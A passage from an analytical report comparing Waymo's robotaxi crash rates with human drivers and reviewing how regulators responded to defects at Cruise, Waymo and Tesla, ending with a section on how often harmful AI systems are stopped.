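| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is almost worthless as evidence either way. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.9 crashes there, and they had 2. With one fewer crash, Waymo would have had a crash rate 48% below the human rate. IIHS's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the difference as 4%, apparently because of rounding. Teoh told ABC7 San Francisco, in *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), that Austin had too little data for an accurate comparison.

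San Francisco matters more, because Waymo's cars drove 16 million miles there. They had 25 crashes, compared with about 38 expected at the human rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The human benchmark is questionable for two reasons, both of which would make Waymo look worse than it was. First, it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo kept roughly to San Francisco itself, where denser traffic probably causes more crashes. Second, the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03 in 2024, mainly because the official mileage jumped by 28%, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

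The mix of cities hardly affects the result. San Francisco, where the human crash rate is low, accounts for a third of Waymo's miles but only an eighth of the human ones, so the pooled human average of 4.06 could overstate Waymo's advantage. But weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Waymo's cars have had too few crashes of some types for those results to be useful. They rear-ended another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They had three crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. With so few crashes, the cars could be either much safer for cyclists than human drivers are or much more dangerous.

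### How does Waymo arrive at 841 fewer injury crashes?

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by September 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. On its safety data page, Waymo gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The rest is multiplication:

- Expected at the human rate: 271.3 × 3.77 ≈ 1,023 injury crashes
- Actual: 271.3 × 0.67 ≈ 182
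- Difference: 841, or 82% fewer

Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes, and the 1,023 for human drivers is an estimate. In a post of 24 September, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person in each crash. That is too confident. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's benchmark, people would have had about 511 injury crashes and Waymo would have prevented about 330, which is still a 64% reduction. An error in the benchmark therefore changes the percentage much less than the number of people spared. Waymo's cars would have the worse record only if the benchmark were more than five times too high.

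The reductions extend to people outside cars. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. On these figures, the lower total does not hide a higher risk for pedestrians, at least for Waymo and these broad groups. Waymo's cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark, which largely settles the question about cyclists that the IIHS study left open. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

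Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, a 95% reduction. In some cities the reduction is 100%, but this can be weak evidence where few crashes were expected. In the Atlanta area, human drivers would have an average of 1.9 serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

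### Is Waymo safer on deaths?

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page from a Texas injury law firm, lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo through August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in a pile-up, NBC Bay Area reported. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 mph for a right turn, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. In Dallas on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo reported that its car had slowed to about 5 mph. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths.

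All three crashes belong in the comparison anyway, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. At 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had two by the end of June. A fleet no safer than people would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. In the table, a fleet with two fatal crashes needs 286 million miles to meet that standard, more than Waymo had driven. The Dallas crash then raised the requirement to 352 million.

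Six is probably too high an estimate for human drivers as well. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people, human drivers on the same streets would also have fewer fatal crashes. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical test of deaths. The record so far is encouraging, especially given the much stronger result for serious injuries, but it doesn't prove that the cars kill fewer people.

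### Is the comparison fair?

The most common complaint is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average includes people who are distracted, tired or impaired. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a machine either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

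Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if these factors never overlapped and every such crash would otherwise have been avoided, removing them would cut human drivers' fatal crashes by only about half. Applying the same cut to injury crashes gives the halved benchmark above, and Waymo still has 64% fewer injury crashes than that. Passengers would often otherwise take a taxi or ride-hailing car, but Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with those drivers.

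A related complaint is that Waymo's cars are new and many human-driven ones are old. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles provides direct evidence on this, though Waymo helped to produce it, working with the insurer Swiss Re. According to Waymo's summary, the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

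A more technical dispute concerns how to count unreported human crashes. About a third of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark to include them. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. The IIHS researchers avoided the correction by leaving out the robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't have reported. They still found 81% fewer injury crashes, so the conclusion holds under both methods.

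The choice of roads makes a bigger difference to the benchmark. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS researchers used averages for whole urban areas. In San Francisco, the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in theirs. The under-reporting correction explains only a small part of this fivefold difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from comparing the dense city with the whole region, although the two comparisons also cover different years. Waymo's choice of streets is more sensible in principle, but it makes the size of the benefit depend heavily on a model. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. Nobody has published how much of the driving was at night, so it means little that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared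 with 27% of human ones.

Robotaxis also drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with no occupants, and Teoh and colleagues say this partly explains the low injury rate. Waymo's best response is its airbag data, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any of the vehicles, the same reduction as for injuries.

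All of this evidence relies on Waymo, which counts its own miles and writes its own crash reports. Parts of nearly all the crash descriptions in the federal database are blacked out. Still, if its cars were no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have had to claim more than three times the miles it drove or hide two thirds of its reportable crashes to look 68% safer in the IIHS study. Fraud on that scale seems unlikely, because federal law requires the reports, other people are usually present at a serious crash, and Waymo publishes its data files for anyone to check. A smaller bias, such as descriptions that make a crash sound milder than it was, would be much harder to detect.

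### What if the software changes?

Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles on more than one version of its software. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts the total at 127 million up to September 2025, so the cars drove more than half of the miles in the nine months after that. Software that Waymo has since replaced drove many of the earlier miles. Waymo argues that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group. Pooling is a fair way to judge whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it doesn't show that the latest release is safe.

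A new release's own driving record would probably reveal a doubling of injury crashes within a month, but it can't provide such a quick check on deaths. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month that quarter. At Waymo's average rate, that means about 11 injury crashes a month, compared with 64 for human drivers over the same distance. A release would need about eight months without a fatal crash to show, by the rule of three, that its fatal crash rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo took less than three months to replace the release that caused the school bus errors.

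The safety record of human drivers also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. A robotaxi that is safer than the human drivers of 2024 may not be safer than those of 2034, whose cars will brake automatically more often.

### What do other robotaxi companies publish?

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable crash rate for its robotaxis. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and as of July 2026 Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Figures for Tesla's driver assistance don't show how safe its robotaxis are, because a human driver corrects many of the system's errors.

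Crash counts can mislead unless they are compared with miles driven. Reyes found 1,434 separate crashes of automated cars in the federal file for June 2025 to July 2026, and Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. Waymo may drive the most, so this doesn't make it the most dangerous operator. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Ten crashes would be a poor record over 1 million miles and an excellent one over 20 million, but nobody outside Zoox can tell which figure is closer to its actual mileage.

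The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe therefore doesn't show that its competitors' cars are. Competitors use different sensors and software and drive on different streets, so a city that admits another company's cars because "robotaxis are safer" is relying on Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. That would be a small burden for companies that already track every car, and it is hard to see why a regulator shouldn't require it.

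### How can a good average hide a dangerous error?

Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, objected in the ABC7 San Francisco report that the IIHS study counts only crashes. It leaves out unsafe behaviour that doesn't cause a collision, and disruptions such as the traffic jam Waymo's cars caused in San Francisco on the Fourth of July. The lower crash rate is real, but he is right that regulators need more information than that.

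TechSpot mentions a 2026 recall of almost 3,900 Waymo cars over behaviour like driving into closed freeway lanes. A robotaxi that does this and hits nothing adds miles but no crashes, so the error makes the crash rate look very slightly better. The comparisons above would leave this error out entirely, because they exclude freeways.

Even an error that eventually hurts someone may barely change the average injury rate. Consider a hypothetical fleet with Waymo's mileage and injury rate, whose cars illegally pass a stopped school bus 20 times a month and hit a child in one pass out of 500. The fleet would injure a child about every two years, but its rate would rise only from 0.670 to 0.672 injury crashes per million miles. No statistical test could detect that increase from month to month, and the fleet would still be over 80% safer than people.

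The error becomes visible when it is counted per encounter instead of per mile. Twenty illegal passes in 17 million miles is a tiny rate, but if the cars met only 2,000 stopped buses, they passed one in a hundred illegally. The fair comparison is with how often human drivers illegally pass the same buses, which cameras on the buses could record. Waymo's actual school bus recall involved no reported collisions, so a crash rate would not have shown that incidents continued after the company had finished its fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after that point.

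The rule of three has a similar weakness, because it treats every mile as a separate trial. An event such as a city-wide power cut could make all the cars fail together. If such an event happens only once every few years, 17 million miles driven in an ordinary month don't test how the cars would handle it.

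## What have authorities done when robotaxis kept making the same error?

In October 2023, California took every driverless Cruise car off its roads after one crash. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, and school districts in two cities have recorded them illegally passing school buses 30 times, yet the cars still carry passengers on city streets. Whether a company gets shut down depends less on the number of errors than on how severe they are, how likely they are to recur, whether anyone knows the cause, whether a restriction can contain them and whether the company has been honest.

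### Cruise: one crash and a missing description

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver might also have hit the woman, but an attentive one would almost certainly not have driven on with a person under the car. Pulling over normally improves safety by getting a damaged car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was designed to clear the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to review the crash, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view but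 the software did not keep track of them.

Cruise met the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed footage that ended with the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to do so but that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted the video. The employees at the meeting did not describe the dragging aloud, although many people at Cruise already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

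On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. InsideEVs quoted the DMV's finding that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and its complaint that Cruise had not initially disclosed all the footage. Cruise could still test with a human behind the wheel. Two days after the suspension, Cruise also stopped driverless operation in other states, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars to make them stay where they were after a crash like this one.

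The crash alone probably doesn't explain a suspension of this length. Cruise estimated in its filing that without the update, a similar collision that risked serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about 5 million miles in total. If the estimate was right, the update dealt with a severe but rare error, and a short halt while Cruise installed it would have been enough.

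But the estimate of how often the crash would recur came from Cruise, which had just failed to tell the DMV the most important fact about it, so the DMV had little reason to trust the estimate. The DMV had also already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. A full suspension of driverless operation was therefore defensible.

The response was also late, coming after Cruise's cars had run for 22 days with a defect that could make them drive over an injured person. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV could have asked it to switch off the pull-over function that week. By leaving the dragging out, Cruise exposed the public to the defect for longer and probably made the eventual response harsher.

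The DMV set no end date and gave Cruise a list of steps for reapplying for the permits. The software update addressed only the technical problem. To restore trust, Cruise replaced much of its leadership, and in 2024 it began driving again in Phoenix with people at the wheel. It never regained the California permits. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension, which had left Cruise without a driverless service in its home city for 14 months, was probably only part of the reason.

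A 2026 California State Assembly paper records that Cruise lost both permits and describes Waymo as the only driverless company with a deployment permit. So when the state restricts Waymo, riders cannot switch to a competitor's robotaxi.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo handled its school bus defect more openly. It discovered the first early start through its own monitoring rather than from a citation. Its engineers found the cause in October 2025, and on 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo told NHTSA that before deciding on a recall, it had also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but it left those rates out of the filing.

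In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so those five passes don't prove that the update failed.

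The January evidence is stronger. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car passing a bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January while pupils were getting on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by then. That was five more in about eight weeks, a period that included school holidays, so there were fewer violations than before but they had not stopped.

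One explanation is that the cars had more than one defect. Waymo's recall covered cars that stopped for a bus and then set off too early. Waymo linked 12 citations to that behaviour, whereas Austin alone had counted 19 passes. Other cars may have passed because they never recognised the bus's signals, and the November update might have fixed the first defect but not the second. Nobody has publicly established whether this happened.

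Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to. The January incident shows that at least one Waymo was still driving in Austin during the morning school run.

The district's request was natural, but it might not have reduced injuries. Suppose Waymo drives 10,000 miles in Austin during those hours each school day, and human drivers would take over all the trips under the restriction. At the injury rates Waymo publishes, the switch would cause about three more injury crashes over 100 school days. Without the restriction, Waymo's cars would make about 30 illegal passes in that time, at 1.5 a week. If one pass in 500 hit a child, the expected number of children hit would be 0.06. The restriction would be worthwhile only if hitting a child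 were at least about 50 times as bad as an average injury crash.

Some people would accept that ratio, since the average injury crash is minor and a child hit beside a school bus may die. But a narrower restriction would have avoided the choice. School districts know where and when their buses stop, so Waymo could have routed its cars around those streets. It could also have made a car that had stopped for a bus wait until the bus drove away. This would have delayed some passengers by a minute or two, which seems reasonable while nobody knew why the cars kept passing stopped buses. Waymo and the authorities both made a mistake by not imposing a restriction like this.

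NHTSA took much longer to question the remedy formally. On 6 November 2026, it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA is also investigating what caused those later incidents. It had kept its original investigation open, but almost ten months passed between the January incident and the query, which is slow for an error that puts children at risk.

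NHTSA can open a query without having found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, quotes Waymo as saying that it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has "received no citations since March". If so, most of the problem may have ended before the query began. But schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. NHTSA has also kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether incidents have become rarer.

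Comparing the number of illegal passes per stopped bus before and after each update would show whether the remedy worked. A photograph in Ekbatani's article shows Waymo testing its software around real school buses with the Austin district in December 2025. Such a test would have been more useful before the August release.

In a separate case, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo reported that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation that listed one incident and one injury, but did not ask Waymo to stop. That was reasonable, because nobody had identified a defect and a careful human driver might also have hit the child.

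### Waymo and the freeway closures

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Its cars first had trouble with closures in Phoenix the following spring, when one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working.

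Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June, after 37 days.

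This looked like a good example of a company shutting down the dangerous part of its own service. The company acted within a day, the restriction matched the fault, and nobody was hurt. But the cars returned without outside evidence that the repair worked.

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the repair, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which police officers hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi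 to slow it down.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones with workers in them. He stressed that they had done so after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

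None of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall led to a collision or an injury, so the case for action depends on what could have happened. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second, and road workers on foot have almost no protection. But the failed repair probably mattered more than how severe a crash could have been. In May, the DMV could reasonably believe that Waymo would find the cause and remove it. By November, Waymo had found a cause, installed a remedy in every affected car and resumed freeway driving, but its cars were still driving into closures.

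Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but eleven in 40 days is a lot for that description, and the clustering of incidents makes it even less convincing. Of the 24 closed-lane incidents in Waymo's two accounts, 18 happened on four days, apparently because several cars met the same closure and made the same error. Waymo's first recall, in early 2024, also followed a repeated error, when two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck minutes apart. Such clusters should be easy to interrupt, because as soon as one car enters a closure, the operator can send every other car another way.

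The DMV's order was not too broad. A narrower one might have barred Waymo only from freeways with planned closures, but Waymo had already tried to avoid those in June, and its cars must also cope with unplanned closures. The order did not restrict Waymo's driving on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. That evidence doesn't cover freeways, so Waymo could not use its low crash rate to argue against the order.

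If anything, the restriction came too late. Waymo had stopped freeway trips within a day of the May incidents, but it evidently kept some cars on freeways after the closure on US 101 and the traffic break, because three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. The DMV acted five days after the traffic break, which is fast for a government department, but Waymo could have halted freeway trips on the evening of the traffic break, 6 November, and prevented those three entries.

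California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo paused freeway trips everywhere it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo was right to do so, because the cars in Phoenix run the same software as those in California, and the first incidents had happened there.

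Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed with an update before it filed the papers. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

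#### What would justify reopening the freeways?

The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, and neither KQED nor Potter mentions a pass mark.

A pass mark would help both sides. By the rule of three, if Waymo's cars met about 300 closures without an error, that would show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1 in 100. Waymo can collect this evidence at little risk to the public because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist had to take over near a closure, that would count as an error.

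However, the 300 closures would all have to be different. If one car handles a row of cones correctly, a second car with the same software probably will too, so the DMV would learn little about how the cars handle other layouts by sending 50 of them past the same cones. The test should include ramp signs partly hidden by a truck, cones with wide gaps, police cars moving slowly across the lanes, and closures at night. Even then, a limit of 1 error in 100 may be too lenient for a fleet that passes many closures every week. The DMV should also compare the result with human drivers, who sometimes enter closed lanes too.

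#### How many cars did the recalls cover?

Reports on Waymo's recalls give several different vehicle counts, which are easy to mistake for errors. The figures below come from NHTSA's documents and from press reports about those documents.

| Date | Action | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | School bus investigation | 2,000 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | School bus recall | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded road recall | 3,791 |
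| June 2026 | Construction zone recall | 3,871 |
| 6 November 2026 | Query into the school bus remedy | 2,895 |
| November 2026 | Closed lane recall | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Manual traffic control recall | 4,488 |

Most of the increase comes from growth in the fleet. The recalls also cover different equipment. The flood recall included the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system (NHTSA, 2026), while the June recall included only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The two November recalls appear to cover the same fleet, so adding them together would count every car twice. The query covers 172 fewer cars than the school bus recall it examines, probably because Waymo has retired some of them.

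Some reports appear to have used an old count. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, describes the 2,895 cars as nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, which matches the June figure of 3,871. Out of 4,488 cars, the share is about 65%. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that also gives the June figure for the November recalls.

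### Why has Tesla received updates instead of a halt?

Most of the Teslas that NHTSA has investigated have a driver. Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems in the cars Tesla sells to the public, so a car heading for a parked fire engine will crash only if the driver also fails to brake.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. The agency eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled just over 2 million cars in December 2023. Autopilot stayed available throughout, and the recall updated it with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

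An update was a practical choice partly because Tesla could send it to 2 million privately owned cars without owners having to visit a garage. NHTSA had also defined the defect as the car's weak supervision of the driver, and software could make that supervision stronger. And since the driver remained responsible, each crash had at least two causes, which made it harder to blame the machine alone.

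But the usual argument against a halt is much weaker here. Unlike stopping a robotaxi fleet, switching off Autopilot leaves the same person in the same car, with automatic emergency braking still working. The driver loses some convenience but isn't stranded. Suspending Autopilot would lead to more deaths only if a driver is safer with it than the same driver is without it, which Tesla's published comparisons have not established. With 13 fatal crashes on record, NHTSA had good grounds to press for a temporary halt, at least on roads Tesla had not designed the feature for.

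In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether Tesla's recall had worked, as it later did for Waymo's school bus recall. Tesla cars with the updated software had already been in 20 crashes that concerned the agency. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so that part was unlikely to do much to protect against inattentive drivers.

Tesla has withdrawn software when it could trace a problem to a particular release. In October 2021, it sent a new test version of Full Self-Driving to some owners, and by the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla returned the cars to the older version within hours, released a corrected version the following day and later recalled 11,704 cars. In February 2023, it recalled about 363,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only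 lane. It stopped giving the system to new users until the fix was ready but let existing users keep it.

Two later investigations concern errors that are harder to trace to one release. In one, NHTSA began examining Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million cars in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. If the cameras can't see well enough in such conditions, this is a performance insufficiency, and an update may not fix it. Preventing the system from operating in poor visibility would be a better remedy. That would work only if the software can detect when it can't see well enough, and NHTSA set out to examine whether it can.

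In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations, including driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The investigation started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told the agency it had dealt with the problem there. Fixing how the cars behave at one junction is quick and sensible, but it doesn't show that they will stop at a similar junction elsewhere.

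Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Within days, passengers had posted videos of driving errors, including a car in the wrong lane, and NHTSA had asked Tesla for information. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee in the car. Regulators should treat errors on those rides as they treat Waymo's, because the main reason for leniency was that a human could intervene.

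None of these federal investigations had led to a halt by the end of 2025. The closest any authority came was over Tesla's advertising, rather than its system's errors. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers about what its driver assistance could do. It gave the company time to change its wording before a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. There is some logic in acting against a misleading name, because a driver who believes that the car drives itself is less likely to correct it.

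### Why did only Cruise lose its permits?

The table compares the main cases by the factors that should matter.

| | Cruise crash | Waymo and school buses | Waymo and freeway closures | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst known result | One serious injury | No known collision | No known collision | At least 13 fatal crashes |
| Recurrence | Rare, by Cruise's estimate | Continued after the update | Continued after the update | Crashes continued after the update |
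| Cause | Known | Known for the first defect only | Only partly known | Driver misuse and weak safeguards |
| Can a restriction contain it? | Not by place or time | Largely, by bus times and routes | Yes, by barring freeways | Yes, by switching off the feature |
| Candour | Regulators not told of the dragging | Waymo reported the defect | Waymo reported the incidents | Tesla disputed the defect and misled buyers |
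| Main response | Suspension | Update | Update, then restriction | Update |

Tesla is the only company in the table whose cases include deaths, so it would rank first on severity alone. It received the mildest response largely because a human was at the wheel. Cruise would rank last if the companies were ordered only by how often the error recurred.

Cruise differed from Waymo mainly in two respects. Its error could happen on any street after a crash, so the DMV could not prevent it by restricting where the cars drove. The DMV also could not rely on Cruise's account. Otherwise, it could have had one function switched off and let the cars return after a short stop. Given both problems, the DMV could do little except suspend the driverless service.

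Waymo's freeway case is the best model of the four, even though the authorities got the response right only on the second attempt. They trusted the company's first remedy, and when it failed, the DMV removed the dangerous part of the service and required evidence before restoring it. NHTSA should have handled the school buses the same way in January 2026. A company that has reported a defect honestly deserves one chance to fix it while the cars keep running, if the error is unlikely to kill anyone in the meantime. If the same error recurs after the fix, the cars should stay out of the situations that produce it until someone other than the company has checked the next fix.

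## Who can stop a faulty AI system, and what makes a stop safe?

California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways with a single order, because the state issues Waymo's permits and Waymo controls every car. Most AI systems need no permit, and some run where their developers can't reach them. Even someone with the authority and means to stop a machine can injure people by halting it in the wrong place or the wrong way.

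### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the same material on each incident and classified it independently, following rules fixed beforehand. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 for analysis.

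Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. The table shows what did so in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| Order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

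Usually an organisation decided to stop the system. Built-in cut-offs, or "kill switches", were the rarest kind of stop. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages, and in 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, leaving a scrape and bruises. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop. Collisions last seconds, so hardly any could count as stopped under this rule, even if the operator grounded its whole fleet the next morning. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often operators suspend systems after an incident,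 the main concern for anyone deciding whether to suspend a fleet.

The study also seems to apply the rule unevenly. It counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although one of the cars had already killed a pedestrian, and that harm was as complete as the child's bruises. The database misses many stops that worked, because a machine rarely makes the news if someone halts it before it hurts anybody. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often dangerous machines stay in use, but it is more useful for showing what was missing when nobody stopped one.

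### What was missing when nobody stopped the system?

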